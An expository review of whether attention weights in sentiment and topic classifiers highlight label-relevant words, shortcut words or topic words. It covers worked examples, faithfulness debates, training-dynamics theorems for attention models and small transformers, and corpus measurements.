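# Attention Weights in Sentiment Classifiers: Telling Label-Relevant Words from Topic Words

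## Attention weights, evaluative words and topical words

Sentiment classification is the task of automatically predicting whether a text, usually a review of a film, restaurant or product, expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. Many neural sentiment classifiers contain an attention layer, which gives each word a weight and builds a summary of the text in which words with higher weights count for more. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so it is easy to display a review as a heat map, with each word shaded according to its weight. People who look at the heat map tend to assume the darkest words decided the outcome.

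Whether attention weights can be read as an explanation of a classifier's prediction depends partly on which words receive high weights. A review of a bad film contains words like "terrible", which express a judgement, and words like "film", which only indicate the subject. It may also contain the name of a director whose films mostly had good reviews in the classifier's training data. The name expresses no judgement but helps to predict the label, so it is the hard case for anyone who reads attention weights as an explanation.

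### From word vectors to a prediction

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, analyse about the simplest classifier that has all the necessary parts. It starts by looking up a vector for each word, a list of numbers (100 of them in their experiments) that training adjusts. Call the vector of the j-th word hⱼ. The model then takes the dot product of hⱼ with a single learned vector v, the context vector, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing by a constant λ, which keeps the numbers moderate, gives the word's attention score:

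aⱼ = (hⱼ · v) / λ

A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores of one text into attention weights, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials in the text:

αⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ)

Next comes the summary of the text, the weighted sum of the word vectors:

h = Σⱼ αⱼ hⱼ

Finally, a linear classifier takes the dot product of this summary with a second learned vector, w, to get a score s = h · w. If s is above zero, the prediction is "positive". The logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) converts s to a probability.

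The last two steps only multiply and add, so their order can change without changing the result. Instead of summing the vectors and then applying w, one can apply w to each word's vector and then sum:

s = Σⱼ αⱼ sⱼ, where sⱼ = hⱼ · w

The word's polarity score, sⱼ, is positive if the word pushes the classifier towards the positive label and negative if it pushes the other way. The output is the sum, over all words, of attention weight times polarity score. These two factors come from different learned vectors, v and w, so a word can have a large value for one without having a large value for the other.

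### A worked example

In the sentence "The Spielberg film was terrible", the name "Spielberg" could have a positive polarity score if reviews of Steven Spielberg's films in the training data were mostly favourable.

| Word | Attention score | Attention weight | Polarity score | Weight × polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Spielberg | 1.5 | 0.30 | +3 | +0.89 |
| film | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
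| was | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| terrible | 2.0 | 0.49 | −4 | −1.96 |

The exponentials of the five scores are 1, 4.48, 1.22, 1 and 7.39, which add up to 15.09. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the word's weight, so "terrible" has a weight of 7.39 / 15.09, or about 0.49. The weights in the column add up to 1.01 because of rounding. The total is −1.07 and the probability of "positive" is 0.26, so the classifier correctly labels the sentence negative.

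"Film" has a weight of 0.08, well below the 0.20 that each of five words would have under equal shares, and its polarity score is zero, so it adds nothing to the total. "Spielberg" has the second-largest weight in the sentence, and its positive score cancels almost half the effect of "terrible". A heat map would make the two words seem to push in the same direction, because attention weights have no sign. If the polarity score of "Spielberg" were −3 instead of +3, every weight would stay the same, and so would the heat map, but the total would fall to −2.85 and the probability of "positive" to about 0.05.

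"The", "film" and "was" have no polarity, but together they receive about a fifth of the attention, which moves the total towards zero. Without them, the total would be −1.36 and the probability 0.20.

### Score against weight

In this model, a word's attention score depends only on its own vector, so "terrible" has the same score in every text. Its weight also depends on the scores of the other words. Adding the word "awful", which also has a score of 2.0, to the example lowers the weight of "terrible" from 0.49 to 0.33. Sun and Lu found the opposite effect in their data: a word with a low score can get a large weight if the other words score even lower. In the three-word text "is this progress", all three words had negative attention scores, but "progress" had the largest weight because its score was somewhat higher than the other two.

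Text length matters for the same reason. An equal share of attention is about 0.056 in a text of 18 words and about 0.005 in one of 183, the average lengths in two of Sun and Lu's datasets, so comparing raw weights between the two would be meaningless. Sun and Lu therefore prefer the attention score as a measure of a word's importance across a whole corpus. They call it an absolute measure, which is a little too strong. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the weights unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores in the same model.

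A word's score also stops being constant in larger classifiers. Many of them pass the word vectors through an encoder before the attention layer, often a recurrent network, which processes the text word by word and carries information along. The vector for "film" then depends partly on the neighbouring words, so its score varies from text to text.

### Kinds of word

A word is label-relevant if its presence helps to predict the label in the training data, for whatever reason. Lu, Mao and Nayak (2020), in *On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models*, measure this by taking all the training texts that contain a word and computing the gap between the share that are positive and the share that are negative. In their film-review data, "powerful" occurred in 36 training texts, all positive, which gives a gap of 1. "Best" occurred in 128, of which 103 were positive, which gives a gap of 0.61.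 They call the measure "topic purity", but "label purity" describes it better here.

Sun and Lu use a signed version of the same count to sort words into positive, negative and neutral ones. Counts of this kind are easy to obtain, but they cannot distinguish a word that expresses an opinion from a word that happens to keep company with opinions. For that, a second property is needed, namely whether the word itself evaluates anything. Taking the two together:

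- Evaluative words, such as "superb" or "terrible", express approval or disapproval, and most of them are label-relevant as a result.
- Topical words without predictive value, such as "film" in a collection of film reviews, occur about equally often under both labels.
- Shortcut words are label-relevant without expressing the sentiment. Many of them are topical, like "Spielberg" in the worked example.

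There are also words like "the" and "was", which are neither evaluative nor topical and which normally predict nothing.

*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) divides words into "genuine" ones, which causally affect the correct label, "spurious" ones, which merely correlate with it, and the rest. One example is a review that praises Spielberg as a storyteller but complains that "this time he just didn't do it for me". A classifier labelled it positive, and Wang and colleagues attribute the error to Spielberg's name, which occurred mostly in positive training texts. The sentence also contains the word "great", however, so the name may not be the only cause. The reasoning behind the example is more convincing. In "Spielberg is a good director", they expect a trained classifier to give high attention to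 both "good" and "Spielberg" and low attention to "director", since the first two both help with the prediction. If so, a high weight shows that a word is useful to the classifier, but not whether it is genuine or spurious. Telling the two apart takes further tests, such as trying the classifier in another domain.

The boundaries are not always sharp. "Delicious" is plainly evaluative, but it is common in restaurant reviews and rare elsewhere, so its distribution is much like that of a shortcut word, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The sentiment of a phrase can also depend on the topic. Pergola, Gui and He (2019), who present a classifier that models topic and sentiment together in *TDAM*, compare two reviews that mention plates not being cleaned. One is praise, because the restaurant served so much food that the children could not finish it. The other is a complaint about a dishwasher.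 The topical words determine how to read the phrase, so a classifier would be wrong to give them no attention. Attention on a topical word is a warning sign only if the word's contribution is unrelated to the opinion.

### When the topic is the label

All of this applies to sentiment. In topic classification, the label is the subject of the text, so the topical words are the label-relevant ones and should get high attention. The same attention layer is used for both tasks, and papers often report on both side by side. One of Sun and Lu's datasets consists of messages about hockey and baseball, with hockey as the "positive" class and baseball as the "negative" one. A positive polarity score there means that a word is typical of hockey, not that it expresses approval.

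Lu and colleagues use "topic word" for any word that indicates the label, because they set up their theory for an artificial topic-classification task. They keep the term for film reviews, where their topic words include "stupid" and "powerful". A reader who took the term in its ordinary sense would conclude that attention favours words like "film" over words like "stupid", which is the reverse of what Lu and colleagues found.

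### How people came to read the weights

Attention weights first appeared in machine translation. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced them to avoid compressing a whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector. For each word of the translation, the model computes a new set of softmax weights over the source sentence and takes the weighted sum of the source vectors. The paper also plots the weights as a grid, with source words along one side and translated words along the other, and recommends this as an intuitive way to inspect which source positions mattered for each translated word. In one plot, the model translates "European Economic Area" into French, and the weights reflect the change in word order, matching "zone" with "Area" and then moving back through the other two words.

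In translation, a reader who knows both languages can check a plot of attention weights, because it is fairly clear which source word a translated word corresponds to. Sentiment classification has no such correspondence to check against. The classifier produces one label and one set of weights for the whole text, and the training data don't record which words should influence the label.

The practice moved to reviews all the same, above all with the Hierarchical Attention Network of Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*. The network applies attention twice. Within each sentence, a recurrent encoder produces a vector for every word in its context, and an attention layer combines these into a sentence vector. A second encoder and a second attention layer do the same with the sentences, and the resulting document vector goes to the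 classifier. The word-level step resembles the formulas above, except that each word vector first passes through a small additional layer:

uⱼ = tanh(W hⱼ + b), αⱼ = exp(uⱼ · v) / Σₖ exp(uₖ · v)

Here W and b are learned parameters, and tanh maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1. Yang and colleagues describe v as a fixed query for informative words. They credit attention with two benefits, accuracy and insight into the classifier's decisions.

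Their heat maps of restaurant reviews support the hopeful reading that attention highlights label-relevant words. The network gives high weight to "delicious", "amazing" and "terrible" and little to sentences full of words like "cocktails", "pasta" and "entree". On questions from Yahoo Answers, where the label is the topic, the highlighted words are topical, such as "zebra" and "camouflage" in a science question and "browsers" in one about computers. The weights also depend on context. In one-star reviews the weights of "good" are mostly low, and they rise with the rating, while "bad" shows the opposite trend. This makes sense because "good" in a one-star review is often part of "not good" or describes a minor redeeming feature.

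The heat maps cover only a few documents, though, and their shading shows the word weight multiplied by the square root of the sentence weight, which keeps important words visible in unimportant sentences. Yang and colleagues also built a version of the network that replaces attention with plain averaging, so that every word and every sentence counts equally. Across six datasets, attention improved accuracy over this version by only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points; on the 2013 Yelp reviews, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.2%. The word vectors and the classifier must therefore be able to largely separate useful words from useless ones without attention weights. Similarly, in the worked example, equal weights of 0.20 give a total of −0.20, which is closer to zero but still negative.

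Reading attention weights to interpret classifiers soon became routine. Pergola and colleagues cite as an advantage of attention that the weights can often give a clue to why a classifier called a sentence positive or negative. The practice has continued despite several years of dispute. Carvallo et al. (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, tested whether displaying the weights helps people who classify medical articles, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists attention weights among the current methods for scoring input words.

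### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its prediction. A heat map can have either quality without the other. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive because of a director's name. A heat map that highlights the word "wonderful" is plausible but unfaithful. One that highlights the name will seem odd to most readers, but it may be faithful and would be useful to a developer.

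Jacovi and Goldberg consider plausible but unfaithful explanations the dangerous kind, because people trust them when they shouldn't. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. They also conclude that people's opinions about whether an explanation looks right can measure only plausibility, which matters for much of the evidence on attention. If attention falls on the same words that human readers would underline, it agrees with those readers, but this does not establish that the classifier used those words.

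Using a heat map to rank words by importance also means assuming that each word contributes independently of the others. This assumption fails even in the simple classifier above, where adding "awful" changes the weight of "terrible". A word's contribution in that classifier depends on two factors, its attention weight and its polarity score, so a faithful account would have to report both.

Attention weights may still be useful as explanations despite these problems. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task. As a hypothetical example, they suggest that a method might fail for question answering but work for the sentiment of film reviews. The best-known objection to attention, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026)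 restates in a survey of explanation methods, is that different sets of weights can lead to nearly the same prediction. Judging how strong this objection is requires experiments that alter the weights.

### Self-attention and the classification token

The classifiers described so far apply attention once or twice, each time with a single context vector. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, use it throughout. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced this design, in which each token (a word or a piece of a word) has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To compute a token's new vector, the model takes the dot product of its query with every key, divides the results by the square root of the number of dimensions in the key vectors, and applies a softmax. The resulting weights determine how much of each token's value goes into the new vector. When queries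 and keys come from the same text, this is self-attention. Each layer runs several of these mechanisms, called attention heads, in parallel. The base version of BERT, a transformer that researchers often adapt to sentiment classification, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) examines this version.

To classify a text, BERT places a special classification token in front of it. Each layer updates the vectors of this token and all the others, and the classifier takes the token's final vector as input. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) points out that this one vector must therefore contain everything the classifier needs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast classifiers, still describes the same arrangement.

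The weights are hard to interpret because there are now 144 sets of them for the classification token alone. Wang and colleagues average the final layer's weights over the heads. By that layer, however, the vector at the position of "film" contains information from the whole text, so attention to that position is not necessarily attention to the word "film". Wang and colleagues also add the sign that the weights lack. They multiply each weight by the probability of the predicted label and make it negative if that label is negative. This gives every word in a text the same sign, so "Spielberg" in the worked example would be negative, like "terrible". Only an average over many texts can show that the name usually accompanies praise.

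### Datasets

A few public collections supply most of the evidence:

- The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains 10,662 short texts from film reviews on a five-point scale; the two-way version, SST-2, leaves out the neutral ones.
- IMDB usually means 50,000 film reviews with positive or negative labels, though Yang and colleagues use a different set of 348,415 reviews with ratings from 1 to 10.
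- Yelp reviews cover restaurants and other local businesses and come with one to five stars.
- Amazon reviews have the same five-point scale and cover products of many kinds, from electronics to pet supplies.
- 20 Newsgroups consists of about 20,000 messages from online discussion groups, and its labels are topics.

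## Theory: how training raises attention on words that predict the label

Training tends to raise the attention weights of label-relevant words, even though the training data do not mark which words matter. This happens because of gradient descent, the procedure that trains almost all neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every parameter a little to lower the loss, a single number that measures the errors in the classifier's predictions. Lu and colleagues worked out how these adjustments affect attention in a classifier simple enough for exact formulas.

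### One label word among random words

Lu and colleagues generate artificial texts. For each text, they pick a random label, one of the few words that belong to that label, and m random filler words from a large dictionary. Word order plays no role and the filler words carry no information about the label, so a classifier has to rely on the one label word.

Their classifier resembles the one in the worked example above, but it has two vectors for every word instead of one. The word vector h goes into the weighted sum that summarises the text. The other vector, the key, is used only to compute the attention score a, which is the key's dot product with a fixed query vector. During training, the length of h and the score a rise together, even though having separate vectors would let either rise alone.

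At the start, all scores are close to zero and all word vectors are very short, so every word has about the same weight. Lu and colleagues assume that the fillers stay in this state, because each filler occurs in far fewer texts than a label word does. For small training steps, the changes in a label word's vector and score then simplify to

dh/dt = c α g

da/dt = (1 − α) (h − r) · dh/dt

α is the word's attention weight, and g is the direction in which shifting the text's summary would lower the loss fastest, averaged over the texts that contain the word. The factor c grows with the learning rate and the share of training texts that contain the word. The average vector of the fillers, r, is close to zero.

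In the first equation, the word's vector moves in the useful direction at a speed proportional to its attention weight. In the second, the score rises whenever the vector is further along that direction than the average filler. This is because extra attention on the word pulls the summary towards h and away from the fillers, which helps only if h is more useful than they are. A longer vector therefore makes the score rise faster, which increases the attention weight and makes the vector grow faster still.

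### The norm-score identity

The two equations lead to a formula that links the score to the length of the vector, its norm. With all filler scores at zero, 1 − α equals m / (m + exp(a)). Dividing the second equation by this quantity, and leaving out r because it is so small, gives

(1 + exp(a)/m) da/dt = h · dh/dt

The left side is the rate of change of a + exp(a)/m, and the right side is the rate of change of half the squared norm of h. Adding up both sides from the start of training, when a and h are about zero, gives

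‖h‖ = √(2 (a + (exp(a) − 1)/m))

(Lu and colleagues measure the norm after multiplying h by the length of the query vector.) With 20 fillers per text, the formula gives these values:

| Attention score | Norm of the word vector | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.88 |

At a score of 3, the norm is about 2.8 and the label word receives half of the attention in the text, up from one twenty-first at the start.

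The identity contains neither g nor the classifier, so it holds for any network on top of the attention layer. It also doesn't contain the direction of a word's vector, which determines the label the word supports in this model. Attention depends on the vector's length, so "superb" and "terrible" have the same attention score if their vectors are equally long, even though the vectors would point in opposite directions.

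### Where training ends

Lu and colleagues also prove a result about the limit of training for a narrower case. The classifier on top must be linear and fixed, with one weight vector per label, none of them a combination of the others. The loss must be cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The attention weight of the label word then approaches 1 in every text, and the loss approaches zero. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, and a longer vector for the label word always lowers it a little more. The vector therefore grows without limit, and by the identity the score must grow with it.

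The proof still relies on the artificial texts, which each have exactly one label word and in which label words are far more frequent than any filler word. Real reviews break both conditions. "The" and "film" are much more common than "terrible", so training adjusts their vectors more often. The argument probably still holds in part, because neutral words occur under both labels and the updates to their vectors largely cancel out, but the theorem does not cover this case.

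*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) derives a similar result from more general assumptions. In its analysis, attention eventually settles on a single token per input and suppresses the rest. That token is only locally optimal, so it may not be the most informative one in the text. Both results describe the limit of very long training, but training for most classifiers stops well before then.

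### Tests on artificial texts

Lu and colleagues generated 800 training texts with four labels and two label words per label. Each text also contained 20 fillers from a dictionary of 5,000. A label word therefore occurred in about 100 training texts, and a filler in about three. They trained three versions of the model, which had either a fixed linear classifier, a trainable linear classifier or a two-layer network on top of the same attention layer. All three classified all 200 test texts correctly. The fillers' scores and vectors hardly changed, as the theory assumes, while the label words' scores ended up about a hundred times larger. In five runs of each version, the measured norms and scores of a randomly chosen label word lay on the curve that the identity predicts.

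To check that growth in the scores and growth in the word vectors reinforce each other, Lu and colleagues froze one or the other. The loss fell fastest when both could change. But both frozen versions still reached 100% accuracy, so attention sped up learning on this task but wasn't necessary for it. The feedback can also run in reverse for a while. If a label word's initial vector points away from the useful direction, its score falls at first, which slows the vector's growth. In one run, the vector took about 370 passes through the training data to start growing faster than it did with frozen scores.

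### Weaker classifiers, sharper attention

Across the three versions, the simpler the classifier on top, the more strongly attention was concentrated and the higher the label words scored. According to Lu and colleagues, training can correct many of a flexible classifier's errors by changing the classifier's own parameters, so the word vectors change less and, by the identity, the scores stay lower.

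The same happened on the real film reviews in SST. With only positive and negative labels, the fixed classifier reached 76.7% accuracy and the trainable one 79.6%. On the five-point scale, they reached 38.5% and 40.5%. Lu and colleagues plot the weights of "best" and "powerful" in one sentence, on a scale that runs to about 0.8 for the fixed classifier but only to 0.18 for the trainable one. Because the less accurate classifier's heat map looks more decisive, someone comparing the two by their heat maps could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

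Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, explain why attention can stay poorly focused even after long training. They fixed the weight on the relevant part of each input and trained only the classifier. Even when that weight was well below 1, the loss eventually went to zero because the classifier learned to work with a diluted signal. By then, more focused attention could hardly reduce the loss further. When the classifier and attention train together, attention therefore improves quickly at first and then stalls.

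Their main experiments used mosaics of small images, but they also tried HateXplain, a dataset of texts labeled "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal", in which annotators marked the words that justify the label. With ordinary attention, only 4.6% of the texts had both a confident correct prediction and nearly all their attention on the marked words. The share rose to 22.6% with a different loss, for which the model classifies each position separately and then averages the probabilities. Accuracy also rose slightly, from 51.6% to 54.6%. When they added a self-attention layer underneath, the same change of loss raised the share from 9.2% to 19.2% but lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 44.7%. Training for accuracy alone does not concentrate attention fully on the relevant words, and concentrating it further can lower accuracy.

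### Frequent words first, pure words later

On SST, most of the 50 words with the highest scores followed the identity closely. The exceptions came in pairs of a frequent word with low label purity and a rarer word with higher purity. Lu and colleagues give the example of "best" and "powerful", which have label purities of 0.61 and 1.

Early in training, the score of "best" rose faster than that of "powerful" because "best" occurred in more than three times as many texts, which made its vector grow faster. But 25 of its 128 texts were negative, and these pushed the vector in the opposite direction. If a text's summary consisted of "best" alone, the loss would be lowest at a probability of 103/128, or about 0.80, for "positive". That corresponds to a polarity score of ln(103/25), or about 1.4. Beyond this point, a longer vector makes the predictions worse on average. "Powerful" has no such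 point because every text that contains it pushes its vector in the same direction. Its vector kept growing, its score overtook that of "best", and the score of "best" began to fall.

Lu and colleagues found the same order across the training set. At several stages of training, they recorded the word with the highest score in each text. At first these words were frequent and had low purity on average. Later, their average frequency fell and their average purity rose. In texts containing one of the five highest-scoring words, the purity of the top word ended up close to 1. The average over all texts stayed lower, and Lu and colleagues suggest this is because some texts have no pure words, or only pure words too rare for training to affect them much.

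The early part of this trend is limited evidence that word frequency matters early in training. All scores start near zero, and Lu and colleagues break ties at random, so the first "top" words are close to a random sample of the running text, which is mostly common words. The comparison between "best" and "powerful" is better evidence.

High purity is also weaker evidence that a word is related to sentiment when the word is rare. In a collection with equally many positive and negative texts, a word that is unrelated to sentiment and occurs in five texts still has a 1 in 16 chance of occurring under one label only. A large vocabulary contains many such words, including names of actors and directors. Their rarity limits how far training can raise their scores, but any attention they gain is due to chance.

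### The classifier learns first, attention second

The identity also implies that a label word's vector becomes useful to the classifier well before the word's attention weight rises much. While the score is small, it is roughly proportional to the square of the vector's norm. With 20 fillers, when the norm has grown to 0.5, the score is only 0.12 and the weight has risen from 0.048 to 0.053.

In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) present this order as a general account of how attention develops. In the first stage, attention is uniform, and the model learns which input words go with which output from how often they occur together. In the second stage, attention moves to the words the model already links to the correct output. Their main case is translation, but they treat sentiment classification as translation into one of two labels. Sun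 and Lu had made nearly the same argument from the gradients of their classifier.

To test the account, Snell and colleagues trained one copy of a model normally and another with all attention weights frozen at equal values. They used the frozen copy to rate each position in a text by the probability the model would give the correct label if all attention were on that position. The position with the most attention in the normal copy was among the top 5% by this rating in 53% of IMDB reviews and 20% of SST texts, compared with 5% and 8% expected by chance. The SST figure is lower partly because only the single highest-rated position counts as a success in texts of up to 20 words.

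Two normal copies with different random starts do not agree perfectly either, so a second normal copy provides a baseline for these figures. On IMDB, the frozen copy predicted the first copy's attention about as well as the second copy did at 87% accuracy, close to its final 90%. So a model that never learned to attend already contains much of the information about where attention will go.

The account works less well once the encoder mixes information between positions, as Snell and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their tests, each text had 40 symbols and was positive if it contained a certain keyword. Early in training with equal attention weights, the keyword's position had the strongest link to the positive label. After longer training, the last position did, because the recurrent encoder had carried the information there. Attention that follows these links would then fall on an irrelevant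 word.

### Proofs for transformers

Later work proves versions of the two-stage account for small transformers. *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer that must detect whether two target words both occur in a text. Half of the texts contain both words, and the rest contain one or neither. Every text also contains the same common word, which stands for words like "the". By the end of the first phase, the transformer classifies all training texts correctly, although its attention has hardly changed. In the second phase, attention and the layers above it change together. The target words attend more to each other and less to the common word, and the predictions become more confident.

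In this proof, the common word acquires a clearly negative polarity score, even though it occurs in every text and so has a label purity of zero. It acts as a threshold because the transformer has no constant term to do so. Suppose each target word has a polarity score of +2 and the common word has −3. With equal weights, the total is positive if both target words are present and negative if one is missing. A neutral word can therefore affect the output even though its presence does not help predict the label.

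Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, ask whether attention could also come first. Their texts are random sequences drawn from d different symbols, with no upper limit on length and an average length of d − 1. A text is positive if it contains one particular symbol, which the model has to learn. With these lengths, half of the texts are positive. The transformer has one attention head and a linear output layer, and is trained to minimise the squared error of its predictions. A classification token attends to all symbols, as in BERT, but there is only one layer, so each attention weight applies to a single symbol rather than to a mixture of symbols from an earlier layer.

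Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that three training procedures each fail for at least one choice of the target symbol: training only the attention weights, training only the output layer, and taking a single attention step from uniform weights before fully training the output layer. Taking one step on the output layer, then one large step on attention, and then training the output layer further works for every target symbol. The output layer has to go first because the attention update depends on how well that layer already separates the target symbol from the others, and without that separation the update has no signal about which symbol to favour.

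In experiments with 50 symbols, one attention step followed by output training gave 76% accuracy, and the three-step schedule gave 100%. The schedule did as well as ordinary joint training on five of six tasks. In the sixth task, a text had to contain two target symbols. The schedule reached 93% on it, attention-only training 94% and joint training 99%. That model had four heads, and Han and Ghoshdastidar suspect that some of them favoured a target symbol by chance from the start. The strict order may therefore apply mainly to small models with few heads.

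### When the informative words are few and faint

In the models so far, a classifier can always recognize a label word once it has learned it. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, study signals partly hidden by noise. Each input has L tokens, and each token is a vector of random noise. In positive inputs, R of the tokens also contain a fixed signal vector of strength θ, at positions that vary from input to input. Negative inputs contain only noise. Their example is a scan in which a small lesion may appear anywhere. A long review with one remark that reveals its sentiment has a similar structure.

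They first ask what each kind of classifier could achieve with ideal parameters as L grows and R stays the same. To avoid errors altogether, a classifier that averages all tokens needs a signal strength that grows faster than √L, and so does a linear classifier with separate weights for every position. For attention, a strength reliably above √(2 log L) is enough. When L rises from 100 to 10,000, √L rises from 10 to 100, but √(2 log L) rises only from 3.0 to 4.3. This advantage depends on the softmax. If each token's weight depends only on its own score, without the division by the total, the required strength is again of order √L.

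Barnfield and colleagues then analyse training for a fixed L, with the number of training examples growing in proportion to the number of dimensions. All parameters start at zero. After the first gradient step, the output weights begin to point towards the signal, but the query is still zero. The second step also moves the query, so here too attention starts to depend on the signal only after the output weights do. After that, they freeze the query and train the output weights fully on fresh data.

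The second step does not always help. With more data, the query lies almost exactly along the line of the signal, but it can point the wrong way, which moves attention away from the informative tokens. The direction depends on the loss, the learning rates, the share of positive examples and the strength of the signal. For the commonly used logistic loss and unequal class sizes, a suitable learning rate for the constant term prevents the problem. Training in this setting is therefore likely, but not guaranteed, to produce high attention on informative words.

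### A different objective groups words by topic

All these models learn to predict a label. Models like BERT first learn to fill in missing words, and *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) shows that this leads to a different pattern of attention. In the paper's artificial texts, every word belongs to exactly one topic, and each document mixes words from several topics. A one-layer transformer has to guess the masked words. Words from the same topic are the best clues to a missing word, so a model that fills in a gap in a passage about music benefits from attending to other words about music.

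Li and colleagues split training into two stages, in line with what they observe in practice. In the first, while attention is still uniform, the value matrix, which determines what each word contributes to the guess, learns to link words of the same topic. For the second, they prove that the best attention weights, given this matrix, are larger on average within a topic than across topics. The proof assumes very long documents and very many topics. It also covers only an average over repetitions of the same word and other words on the same topic, because the loss does not depend on how attention is divided between the two.

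The effect also appears in real models, though it is modest. Li and colleagues sorted words from Wikipedia into 100 topics, left out very common function words and kept the words most typical of each topic. In BERT, attention between different words on the same topic was 1.22 to 1.32 times as high as between words on different topics, depending on how many words they kept. In ELECTRA, a related model, the ratio was 1.95 to 2.14. In a BERT with random parameters, the ratio was 1.00, so the pattern comes from training.

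As in Lu and colleagues' classifier, attention rises on words that help with the prediction, and the training objective determines which words those are. "Film" and "director" help predict each other when one is missing, but neither may help predict a sentiment label. A sentiment classifier that starts from BERT has already been trained to predict missing words, so it does not begin with the uniform attention that Lu and colleagues assume. Their theorem does not show how much of the grouping by topic remains after training on sentiment.

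Attention changes differently when a model learns to predict the next word. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer on sequences in which each token either repeats the previous one or is a fresh draw from fixed frequencies, with one token more common than the others. Attention barely changes at first, while the word vectors adapt to these frequencies. It then concentrates on the most frequent token, and later this focus weakens. A new cycle begins when the model starts to distinguish the rarer tokens. The shift away from frequent tokens resembles the case of "best" and "powerful", but label purity cannot be its cause because this task has no labels. Chen and colleagues also observed such cycles in training on WikiText (real English text) and TinyStories (synthetic English text).

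### What the theorems leave out

Sentiment often depends on combinations of words. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) includes an example in which the label depends on pairs such as "very good" and "not good", each with its own polarity. A theory with one score per word cannot represent this, because "good" would have the same score in both. Lu and colleagues partly addressed this by adding a layer that merges the vectors of neighbouring words. On artificial texts in which certain word pairs indicated the label, this model reached 99.9% accuracy, and norm and score again rose together.

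Pairs do not help with shortcut words, though. "Spielberg film" can have the same label purity as "not good", and the theory does not distinguish an evaluative word or phrase from a shortcut of equal frequency and purity. Lu and colleagues' equations include a word's frequency, its current vector and score, and the direction that lowers the loss, but not its meaning. If we swapped "terrible" and "Spielberg" throughout the training data, along with their initial vectors and keys, training would produce the same classifier with the two words' parameters swapped.

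Two words with equal frequency and purity could still end up with different scores because of the other words in their texts. Training pushes a word's vector through the texts that contain it, and the push weakens in texts that the classifier already gets right. A director's name that usually appears next to "wonderful" or "superb" would therefore receive less of a push late in training than a name that often appears without such words. Lu and colleagues' artificial texts rule this out, since each has only one label word. The effect depends on whether a word is redundant, so an evaluative word that usually appears beside other evaluative words would also receive less of a push.

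## Corpus measurements: which words trained classifiers attend to

The theory predicts high attention on words that are frequent and occur mostly under one label, whatever they mean. To check this on real texts, researchers train a classifier, record the attention on each word and compare groups of words. The result depends heavily on how they form the groups. Sorting words by how often each occurs under each label shows whether attention follows the label. To test whether it follows sentiment, researchers need an outside source, such as people's ratings of how pleasant a word is.

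### What moves a word's attention score

Sun and Lu first observed in heat maps that the largest weights in some texts fell on adjectives and adverbs that clearly indicated the label, while equally clear words in other texts received little weight, especially under certain training settings. Since a word's weight varies from text to text, they instead analysed how training changes its attention score in a classifier without an encoder, which let them plot one value per word for the whole vocabulary.

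For a word with vector h, they derive the rate of change

da/dt = (1/N) [ (v · w / λ) π + (‖v‖² / λ²) ρ + F / λ² ]

where N is the number of training texts, v the context vector, w the classifier's vector and λ the scaling factor that divides every attention score. The quantities π and ρ are sums over all occurrences of the word in the training texts:

π = Σ y β α

ρ = Σ y β α (sₕ − s)

Here y is +1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one, α is the word's attention weight in that text, sₕ is the word's polarity score and s is the total for the text. The factor β is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label, so texts it already classifies confidently and correctly contribute little.

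The sum ρ tends to be larger for label-relevant words, whether positive or negative. "Superb" in a positive text has a polarity score above the text's total, so y and the difference are both positive, and so is their product. The product is also positive for "terrible" in a negative text, because both factors are negative. For neutral words, Sun and Lu expect ρ to be about zero near the end of training. F acts in the same direction as ρ. It comes from changes in the context vector, which moves towards words that are more polar than their texts and so also raises the scores of words with similar vectors.

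The sum π, which has opposite signs for positive and negative words, appears in the formula because the same vector determines both a word's attention score and its sentiment. When training moves "superb" towards w to make it count as more positive, its dot product with v also changes, unless v and w are at right angles. If v · w is negative, the attention scores of positive words fall and those of negative words rise. This doesn't happen in Lu and colleagues' model because each word has a separate key, and their norm-score identity is the same for both labels.

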